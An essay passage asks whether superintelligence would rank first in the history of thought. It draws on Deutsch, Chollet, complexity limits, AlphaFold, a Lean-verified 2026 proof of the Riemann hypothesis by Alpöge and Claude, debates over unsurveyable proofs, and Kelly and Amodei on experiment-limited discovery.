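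Deutsch answers that people can have the faster hardware too. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Even if somebody could, a person who did most of their thinking on the new hardware would be very unlike any earlier thinker. A contributor to the discussion of universal explainers allows that a gradually augmented version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubts that it could explain what it knew to his present self. Deutsch's argument is therefore a good reason to think that people could take part in the change, but a much weaker reason to think the change would be small. If the machine reached a result a million years before people otherwise would, then on the measure MacAskill and colleagues propose, it would deserve credit for those million years of having the result, which is about 200 times as long as writing has existed.

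I think Deutsch's history is a better objection than his theory of computation. He argues that human ancestors could think for hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing improved. He blames cultures that trained children to copy their elders exactly and to dread anything new. If he is right, thinkers have already appeared once on Earth without any explosion of discovery. Discovery sped up only when some societies began to tolerate criticism, long after brains had reached their modern form. The Enlightenment might then have mattered more for discovery than the evolution of the thinker, and a new kind of thinker in a bad intellectual culture might discover very little.

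The evidence for this is thin, since nobody knows how prehistoric parents treated an inventive child. Henrich's work suggests that small, scattered populations would also explain the stasis. Deutsch replies that population has never been the biggest factor, and cites ancient Athens, which achieved far more than its size would predict.

Deutsch would also want some sign that the machine was thinking at all. He discussed this with Altman on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him. In his view, a machine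 that found the theory because it was told to look would not yet have shown that it was a new knower.

### Chollet on brains and civilisations

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain achieves little by itself. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of the essay. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can do, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

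Chollet meant the point about bodies literally. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he says that a brain comes with built-in assumptions about hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, and needs these assumptions to start controlling the body. In the essay, he also asks whether a new human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would last more than a few days.

Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner an almost supernatural ability to shape the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) calls this a good description of a human as seen by a chimpanzee. It adds that the civilisation of 2017 had something like magic by the standards of 1517. The second comparison helps Chollet, because people in 1517 had the same brains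 as people in 2017 but lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge and equipment. The chimpanzee is the better example for his critics, although Herrmann and colleagues found that small children's advantage over apes lies mainly in learning from others.

Chollet's argument is strong against the idea of a machine that becomes a genius in isolation. It is weaker against a machine smarter than humanity, because that standard already compares the machine with a civilisation. Such a machine also wouldn't have to start from nothing. Riemer and Peter remark that today's models have trained on more text than any human could read in a thousand lifetimes, so if human intelligence lies mostly in recorded knowledge, a machine can draw on that knowledge too.

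Chollet has since spent years designing tests of something close to general intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads, and intelligence to building roads to new places. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use problems that a system should not have been able to practise. At that time the best systems scored 1 or 2 per cent on the second version of the test. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, had "plateaued on true generalization".

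Scores on the second version have since risen steeply. By early 2026 the best systems were solving more than half of its problems, which weakens the view that the plateau showed machines would stay poor at unfamiliar tasks. But Chollet's remark was about pretraining, and other methods may have produced the gains. The gains are also weak evidence against his 2017 essay, which argued that a brain can do little without a civilisation around it.

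### Problems that stay hard

Some problems are hard for any mind because the work needed to solve them grows so fast as they get larger. A lock with n switches, each either on or off, has 2ⁿ combinations. If only one combination opens it and a wrong one gives no hint about the right one, each extra switch doubles the work. A machine that tries a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years to try every combination on a lock with 60 switches.

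A machine a million times faster could deal with 80 switches in roughly the same 37 years, because a million is about 2²⁰. In general, a machine that can take S steps can manage n = log₂ S switches, so multiplying S by a million adds about 20 switches. Another millionfold increase would add another 20. Superintelligence would therefore manage only modestly larger locks, despite taking enormously more steps.

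Forecasting has a similar limit in chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that errors double every two days. If measurements become a thousand times more accurate, the initial error is a thousand times smaller and takes about ten more doublings to reach the same size (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000), so the forecast stays useful for about 20 more days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. In the real atmosphere, small errors probably grow faster than large ones, so better measurements would extend the forecast even less.

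Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith build a more general argument on systems like these in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A brain, a language or an economy is a complex system in their sense. It keeps changing its own parts and the ways they interact, so data from its past are not a fair sample of its future. The solar system, by contrast, has fixed parts that obey fixed equations, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to reproduce it on a computer. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, so they think nobody will ever build a machine that matches it.

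That conclusion is about whether people can build the machine, whereas the claim is about what it would mean if they did. It also seems too strong, since an engineer need not copy a brain to get its results. Kelly points out that aircraft fly with fixed wings and propellers, although every flying animal flaps its wings. The objection still supports a limit on what the machine could know. It could not predict next century's politics in detail, and if it took part in politics, it would make them harder to predict.

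People can understand a system without being able to predict it. Meteorologists know why they can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, and they can still say that July will probably be warmer than January. In conversation with Patel, Deutsch made a similar point about functions that no procedure can evaluate. If one appeared in the laws of physics, he said, physicists would write it down as f(x) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the physical world.

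### What happened with proteins

The lock was hard to open because there were no clues to narrow the search. Most problems that scientists care about have some structure, which may allow a short cut. Protein folding is a good example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many for any computer to try. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding the best fold, even in simplified models, belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

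Biologists nevertheless got the predictions they wanted. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, say the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structure was solved in 2020, when DeepMind, the company Demis Hassabis co-founded, produced AlphaFold 2. Hassabis is not a neutral judge, but the organisers of an independent prediction contest also regarded the problem as largely solved for single proteins.

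The proofs still hold after AlphaFold 2, because they concern the hardest chains anyone could construct, and living things don't use those. Evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably, often in less than a second, so the chains in nature are unusually easy ones. The program could also learn from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and it does less well with proteins that have no settled shape. So a proof that a problem is hard in general is a poor guide to how hard the cases people meet will be. The travelling salesman problem is also hard in general, but by 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, although trying every route would have been hopeless.

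Codes can remain hard to break even for a very intelligent machine, because their designers look for problems without short cuts. A superintelligence might be unable to read a well-encrypted message. This would matter a great deal to spies, but finding the secret key to somebody's email would not reveal a deep truth about the world. Nobody knows how many important problems are like codebreaking and how many are like predicting the shapes of proteins, where short cuts exist. A mind that was better at finding structure might discover short cuts in some problems that seem to have none.

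### How near the ceiling people are

Kelly notes that temperature, space, time and speed all seem to be finite, infers that reason is too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Perhaps people are. But speed has a maximum and a cheetah runs far below it, so the existence of a maximum for reason is not evidence that people have reached it.

Chalmers took the opposite view in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a debate moderated by Brockman (2019). He said that the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed fill only the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. His opponent, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, agreed with almost all of this, but compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which would be possible but foolish to build. The size of the space also doesn't prove Chalmers right, because the best possible minds might all be in the human corner.

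One reason to doubt that people are close to the limit of intelligence is that the limits on human brains have little to do with the limits on thought. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to run on the energy that a foraging animal could find. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light. It would be a strange coincidence if the best brain evolution could make under these conditions were also about the best mind physics allows. In some subjects, though, people may be close to the limit.

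Perfect play sets a limit on skill in games, and humans are close to that limit in some games and far from it in others. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. At draughts, the American champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years. When Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, it became clear that Tinsley had been very close to perfect. At chess, programs now beat human champions almost every time, though those champions may once have seemed just as close to perfection.

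## Do proofs that nobody understands count as thought?

The rules of a game settle who has won, but success in mathematics is harder to measure because people also have to decide which questions are worth asking and what would make a good answer. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics. Other programs confirmed the proof a day after Alpöge announced it, before anybody had understood it. A superintelligence would presumably produce many results like this one. They would belong to the history of thought only if a discovery adds to thought even when no person can follow it.

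### What the hypothesis states

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied what mathematicians now call the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains that the extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, called the nontrivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. An online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2, but checking finitely many zeros can't prove that the hypothesis holds for all of them.

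The zeros matter because they control how closely the prime numbers follow their average pattern. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's method estimates about 78,627, an error of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the error up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x. A single zero with real part 3/4 would produce errors of roughly x^(3/4), which is far larger when x is large.

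### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

On 20 November Alpöge put a four-page note and fourteen compressed files on his website. The files held about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They covered the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a larger family of functions. There was no version written for people. The note mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that newspapers repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said three days later that he had been joking.

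The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as x³ has at 0. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for five of them, there are at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

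Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and found the setting in which they might work for the whole numbers. In that setting, a repeated zero could be replaced by a theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The argument needed a chain of these lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The work took about six weeks, and he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He warns in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

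If this account is right, Claude was more than a library, which is what Farrell and colleagues compare large models to. Alpöge chose the problem and the direction, but Claude supplied some of the decisive ideas. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. But Alpöge's account is the only one, and he works for the company that sells Claude. The company had floated on the stock market the day before. He called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation was false. The Lean files show that the proof works, but they cannot show who had which idea.

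### What the checkers certified

When someone compiles a Lean proof, a small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) stresses that nobody then needs to read the proof to know that it proves its statement.

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, certified that both the statement and the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis were correct. They had to rule out several kinds of error, the first being that the code proved the wrong statement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm the claim at the top of a file, but cannot confirm that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis.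 Alpöge used the library's existing wording of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Anyone who doubts that the claim is the right one can therefore check a short statement and its definitions without reading the 17 million lines of code.

The second danger was a hidden assumption. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that checks documented by Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The third danger was a bug in the kernel, so the checkers also checked the proof with programs that other people had written in other languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.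 The checkers also worked from an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

After all this, a mistake is probably less likely than in most theorems published in journals, where two or three referees may be the only people who read every line. But a kernel will accept a million lines of drudgery as well as an elegant idea. Poincaré's conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem also gained complete formal proofs in 2026, years after mathematicians had understood the arguments. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified before mathematicians understood it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped with the verification, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

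### How far people have got with it

Even experts in Lean found the original files hard to read. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code and that the rest built the theory it needed. They tried deleting everything the main theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

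On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines with explanations and one of about 76,000. Claude wrote the code and the documentation under their direction. Some of the reduction came from replacing whole sections with different arguments, so the work was partly new mathematics. Several independent checkers accepted the result, but at that point no mathematician had read it through.

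Explanations written for people followed quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the main argument in 15 steps, with help from three AI systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the argument's central ideas, a conflict between how divisible certain objects must be and how large they can be. As a simple illustration, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. Two other expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and a team in Zagreb says its AI-assisted article appears to be the first readable account of the whole proof, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

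MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on 2 December. A note that short must rely on a lot of earlier theory, and it may convey the plan of the proof better than the details. Root.cz noted around the same time that the long expositions had not yet had a full independent review by people. Still, the description "a proof that nobody understands", which was fair on 21 November, was much less fair twelve days later.

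### A rival proof and an undecided prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's 900-page draft of a claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo said he had spent twelve years on it. Vakil insisted that it was entirely human work, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*. There is no Lean version. Datta reports that Masullo called the paper incomplete but released it anyway because of Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, so it is not yet known whether the proof is correct.

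The answer matters for judging how long people would have needed to reach the result without the machine. If Masullo can close the gaps within a few years, Alpöge and Claude gave the world a shorter head start than Newton did with calculus. If he can't, the head start might be decades. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, and people working without AI would presumably have needed longer.

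The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules normally require publication in a journal, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could win the prize.

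### The other results of 2026

The proof came at the end of six months of new mathematical results from AI. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August Anthropic published a smaller result on the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude had produced when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and a colleague examined the argument, and another colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passed the standard check.

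Another of Clay's million-dollar problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and a breakdown under a smooth outside force counts as a solution under the official wording. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted Lean-checked proofs of forced breakdowns for three related sets of equations. They also announced a result for a modified form of Navier–Stokes, but had not finished checking it in Lean. On the same day OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem itself, reportedly using 10,000 AI systems and $15 million. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. All of these results are too recent to have met Clay's two-year rule.

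In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without them could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The most famous concern the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. OpenAI's results put that number at 11/12 and then 7/8; the full Riemann hypothesis would make it 1/2. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists outsiders who have since formalised parts of the collection, including Alex Kontorovich, who wrote a separate Lean proof of the 11/12 result. The collection therefore ranges from theorems that outsiders have independently confirmed to arguments with no formal check.

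Few people had expected this pace. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of Clay's problems by the end of the year. In his 2014 book, Bostrom had imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof took six weeks and a data centre, which might mean that superintelligence is close or that proving the hypothesis never required it. Success in mathematics also might not carry over to other fields.

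### A theorem is a theorem

One view is that a result counts as a contribution regardless of who understands it. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has held something close to this for decades, and he credits his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The Riemann hypothesis supports this view. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". The proof made all of them unconditional in one day. Nobody needs to know why the hypothesis is true to use them, just as an engineer can use a table of integrals without deriving it. People are already building on OpenAI's results this way, and one person has used its formal theorem about zeros to prove facts about a different kind of number system.

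But if only the truth of the statement counts, as this view holds, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters less than one might expect. Nearly all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, which is why they had built so much on it, so Alpöge and Claude turned near-certainty into certainty. A disproof would have changed far more of what people believed. Anyone who thinks the proof was a historic achievement must value something else about it, such as its difficulty or the ideas in it.

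### Mathematics as explanation

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that counting theorems is a poor way to answer. He had learned this from his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved a rapid series of theorems about them, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was solving all its open problems. He thought more remained to do than they believed. His papers had given them his results without the way of thinking that produced them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others to think as he did, and he proved fewer theorems himself so that they could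 prove more.

A machine that published thousands of theorems a week could empty every field in this way. Several mathematicians reacted to the Riemann proof much as Thurston might have. Maksym Radziwiłł, whom Alpöge's note thanks, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics aims to answer the question "why?" and that this result "doesn't answer it at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* presents his remark as a response to the proof. Andrew Granville called the release "garbled", and Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. Tao had said in March, before the proof, that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. On that view, the statement matters less than what people learn while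 proving it.

Users of Lean also disagree about this. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues that mathematics will be better off if people formalise proofs to illuminate them, rather than merely "obtaining code that verifies the final statement".

Thurston's standard is hard to apply strictly, though, because mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they have never read. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a sort of periodic table of symmetry, took about a hundred people thousands of journal pages, and probably no one person ever followed all of it. Mathematicians accepted it because somebody understood each part. If that is enough, understanding can belong to a community, and we need a reason why a machine could not be a member.

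### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

Philosophers argued about unreadable proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They also showed that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so there is no such map. The second part took over a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could check it by hand.

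In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be convincing, formalisable, and possible for a person to survey from beginning to end. He objected that Appel and Haken's argument failed the last test. In his view, anyone who accepted it was relying partly on an experiment, running a machine and trusting its output, so calling it a proof changed the meaning of the word.

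Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the normal way, then begins to write that some proofs are too long to include but that he has checked them himself. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but his prestige is so great that they accept all the results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised form of proof. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer differed from this.

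In 1980 Paul Teller replied that being able to survey a proof lets people find out that it is a proof, but is not part of what makes it one. Lean strengthens his reply. A superintelligence would be very like Simon, but people who check its work with Lean can trust a small kernel instead. Other people wrote the kernel, and its results do not depend on the prover's reputation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the four-colour proof, which removed most of the remaining doubt about its correctness but did not answer Thurston's complaint. He thought that mathematicians were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem is true, and that doubts about correctness had little to do with it.

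### Proofs as raw material

James Maynard of Oxford takes a more patient view. He was "super excited" by the Riemann proof and found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, but he thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Bridson called the announcement one of "historic significance" and expected understanding the proof to take time. Both treat the Lean files as raw material from which people may extract ideas.

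How much there is to extract depends on the proof. Two decades after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, other mathematicians had cut the list of arrangements to 633, but every accepted proof still needs a computer. Fifty years of work have shortened the calculation without explaining much more. The Riemann proof already looks more promising, because its length seems to come from missing background theory and clumsy construction. Most of it builds standard tools, and one rewrite made it more than two hundred times shorter.

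Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Mathematicians can learn a lot from a proof like that because they already know the parts and only need to see how they fit together. Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof used completely different ingredients, and Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was new theory.

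Reading takes time, however, and AI systems are increasing the number of proofs much faster than the number of readers. Yates suggests that producing mathematics may stop being the bottleneck. Mathematicians will want machines to explain results as well as find them, and the machines' record at explaining is mixed so far. OpenAI published a 199-page AI-written paper with its quasi-Riemann proof, and researchers complained about how badly AI explains its arguments. Alpöge found that the first theorem in Claude's own write-up began with the observation that a number different from 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2, which readers would already know. But AI systems also helped with most of the expositions that appeared within a fortnight.

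### Whether the machine was thinking

On all these positions, whether a proof counts as thought depends on what people get from it. But perhaps the proof already counted as thought when the machine produced it, whether or not anyone read it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered how one might tell whether a machine thinks. A critic had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing proposed an oral examination. If the machine's sonnet compared someone to a summer's day, an examiner could ask it whether "a spring day" would do as well. A machine that kept giving sensible answers would have shown as much understanding as examiners ever get from a student.

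John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that such answers prove nothing. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The instructions are so good that people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker, but he does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, and still not know what any symbol meant.

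Dennett thought the example misled people by making the program seem simple. A program that could hold such a conversation would need vast knowledge of the world and of itself, and picturing a man with slips of paper hides this. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for things that do clever work without knowing why. Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and Turing's machines can do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. But Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many such competences working together. So he and Searle disagreed about whether enough competence of the right kind would amount to understanding.

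Lean's kernel is one of the clearest examples of competence without comprehension, because it can check a proof of a theorem about prime numbers but cannot answer questions about them.

Claude is a harder case. To check whether a student understands a proof, an examiner might ask them to shorten it, replace a clumsy step with a different argument, or guess how a construction should scale. Claude has done all three, though with people directing it. Its pedantic write-up counts against it, but many people who understand a subject explain it badly. The evidence for some understanding is fairly good by Turing's test but weaker by Deutsch's, because Deutsch wanted a machine to choose its own problem, and Alpöge had dreamed of solving this one since he was a student. None of this should change Searle's mind, since his argument applies to every program however well it performs. More proofs therefore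 won't settle that dispute, though they can show how much a system can do.

### What the positions do to the claim

If a theorem counts no matter who understands it, the content reading doesn't require human understanding, and a superintelligence could make the greatest additions to knowledge in history even if people ignored them. Somebody would still have to judge which additions mattered. On Kahane's view, a trillion idle theorems would have little value, and mathematicians have so far judged a result's importance partly by how much it explains.

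Thurston's view is much less favourable to the claim, because he measures progress by what people come to understand. On his measure, a machine that produced proofs far faster than people could understand them would add less to thought than a slower one that taught well, and writing or print might still rank higher. A defender of the claim can answer that the machine's own understanding should count too. That answer works only if Dennett is right about what understanding is, so someone who sides with Searle cannot use it. The knower reading depends on the same dispute.

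For those who see proofs as raw material, how high a superintelligence ranks in the history of thought would depend on how much of its work people eventually understood, and so on how well machines explain and how much time people give to learning. Their view would not count any truths that humans cannot understand. The Riemann proof is no evidence that such truths exist, because people could state the problem, a person chose the approach, and mathematicians were reading accounts of the argument within weeks. The proof shows that a machine can get ahead of human understanding, but people may still catch up.

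Mathematics is also unusual in that people can check a result whose proof they cannot follow. They can read the short statement of the result themselves and rely on a small program, called a kernel, to verify the proof. No such program exists for a theory of consciousness or a plan for an economy, so relying on a machine's results in those areas is a problem for alignment as well as for the history of thought.

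## Does thinking or experiment set the pace of discovery?

Other programs confirmed the Riemann proof in a day. But a biologist testing a new theory of ageing has to breed mice and wait for them to grow old, however good the theory is. If most of science works like this, a machine that thought a million times faster than people would spend nearly all its time waiting for results. It might do centuries of research in a few years, but only in subjects that need no laboratory.

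### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kelly raised this objection in *Thinkism*, published in The Technium in September 2008. He used "thinkism" for the idea that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He criticized a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

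He argued that nobody could find out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature on it, because scientists have not yet collected enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A fast simulation of a cell would not remove the need for experiments either, because somebody would have to check it against real cells, which would still live at their normal speed.

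Kelly overstates this a little. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Einstein needed no new observations to explain it, though many physicists waited for the eclipse expeditions of 1919 before they believed him. Old data can support discoveries that nobody has made yet, and a better thinker might make many of them.

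Kelly objects to the expected speed of the change more than to its size. He thinks a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no person would ask. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) found it hard to imagine anything that would change everything as much as cheap, powerful AI, and expected it to disrupt life hundreds of times more than electricity did. Someone could agree with him about thinkism and still rank superintelligence first. But the machine would deserve less credit for discoveries that depend on slow experiments. If a discovery requires a forty-year study, people running the same study might have made it almost as soon.

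### When thinking takes no time

Suppose that thinking takes 40 per cent of a research project's time and experiments take the other 60 per cent. If a machine does the thinking s times as fast and nothing else changes, the project runs this many times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as people makes the project 1.56 times as fast, and one that thinks instantly makes it 1.67 times as fast. The first machine already provides most of the possible gain, so a superintelligence would add very little.

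The calculation assumes that the machine runs the same experiments people would have run. If thinking were instant and its quality also halved the time spent on experiments, the project would go 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require cutting experiments to a sixth of their current time, and a hundredfold gain to a sixtieth. The share of time scientists spend thinking therefore matters less than whether a better thinker could manage with fewer or shorter experiments.

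### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to work in biology and expects gains of about this size. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected the idea that such a workforce would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He suggested that people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists ask about the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He listed five things that might run short when intelligence is plentiful:

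- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much better than people do.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and an unwillingness to change their habits.
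- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

Amodei thinks most of these limits will loosen over time. A machine that lacks data could help build a bigger accelerator, and one that has to wait for animal experiments could find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish.

In biology, he estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. Examples include CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing. He thought that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years after they first became possible. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concluded that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to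 10 years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time.

He also expected clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than they seem. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

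His main example of a late discovery is less clear than he suggests. He says that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. They spent at least part of that time waiting for data, because they could not work out what CRISPR did for the bacteria until they had sequenced enough viruses to notice that it contained pieces of viral DNA. This suggested that it was a defence against viruses, which they confirmed in 2007 by exposing yoghurt bacteria to viruses. And if the same few people keep making the big discoveries, that may be because they are unusually clever or because they have unusually good laboratories.

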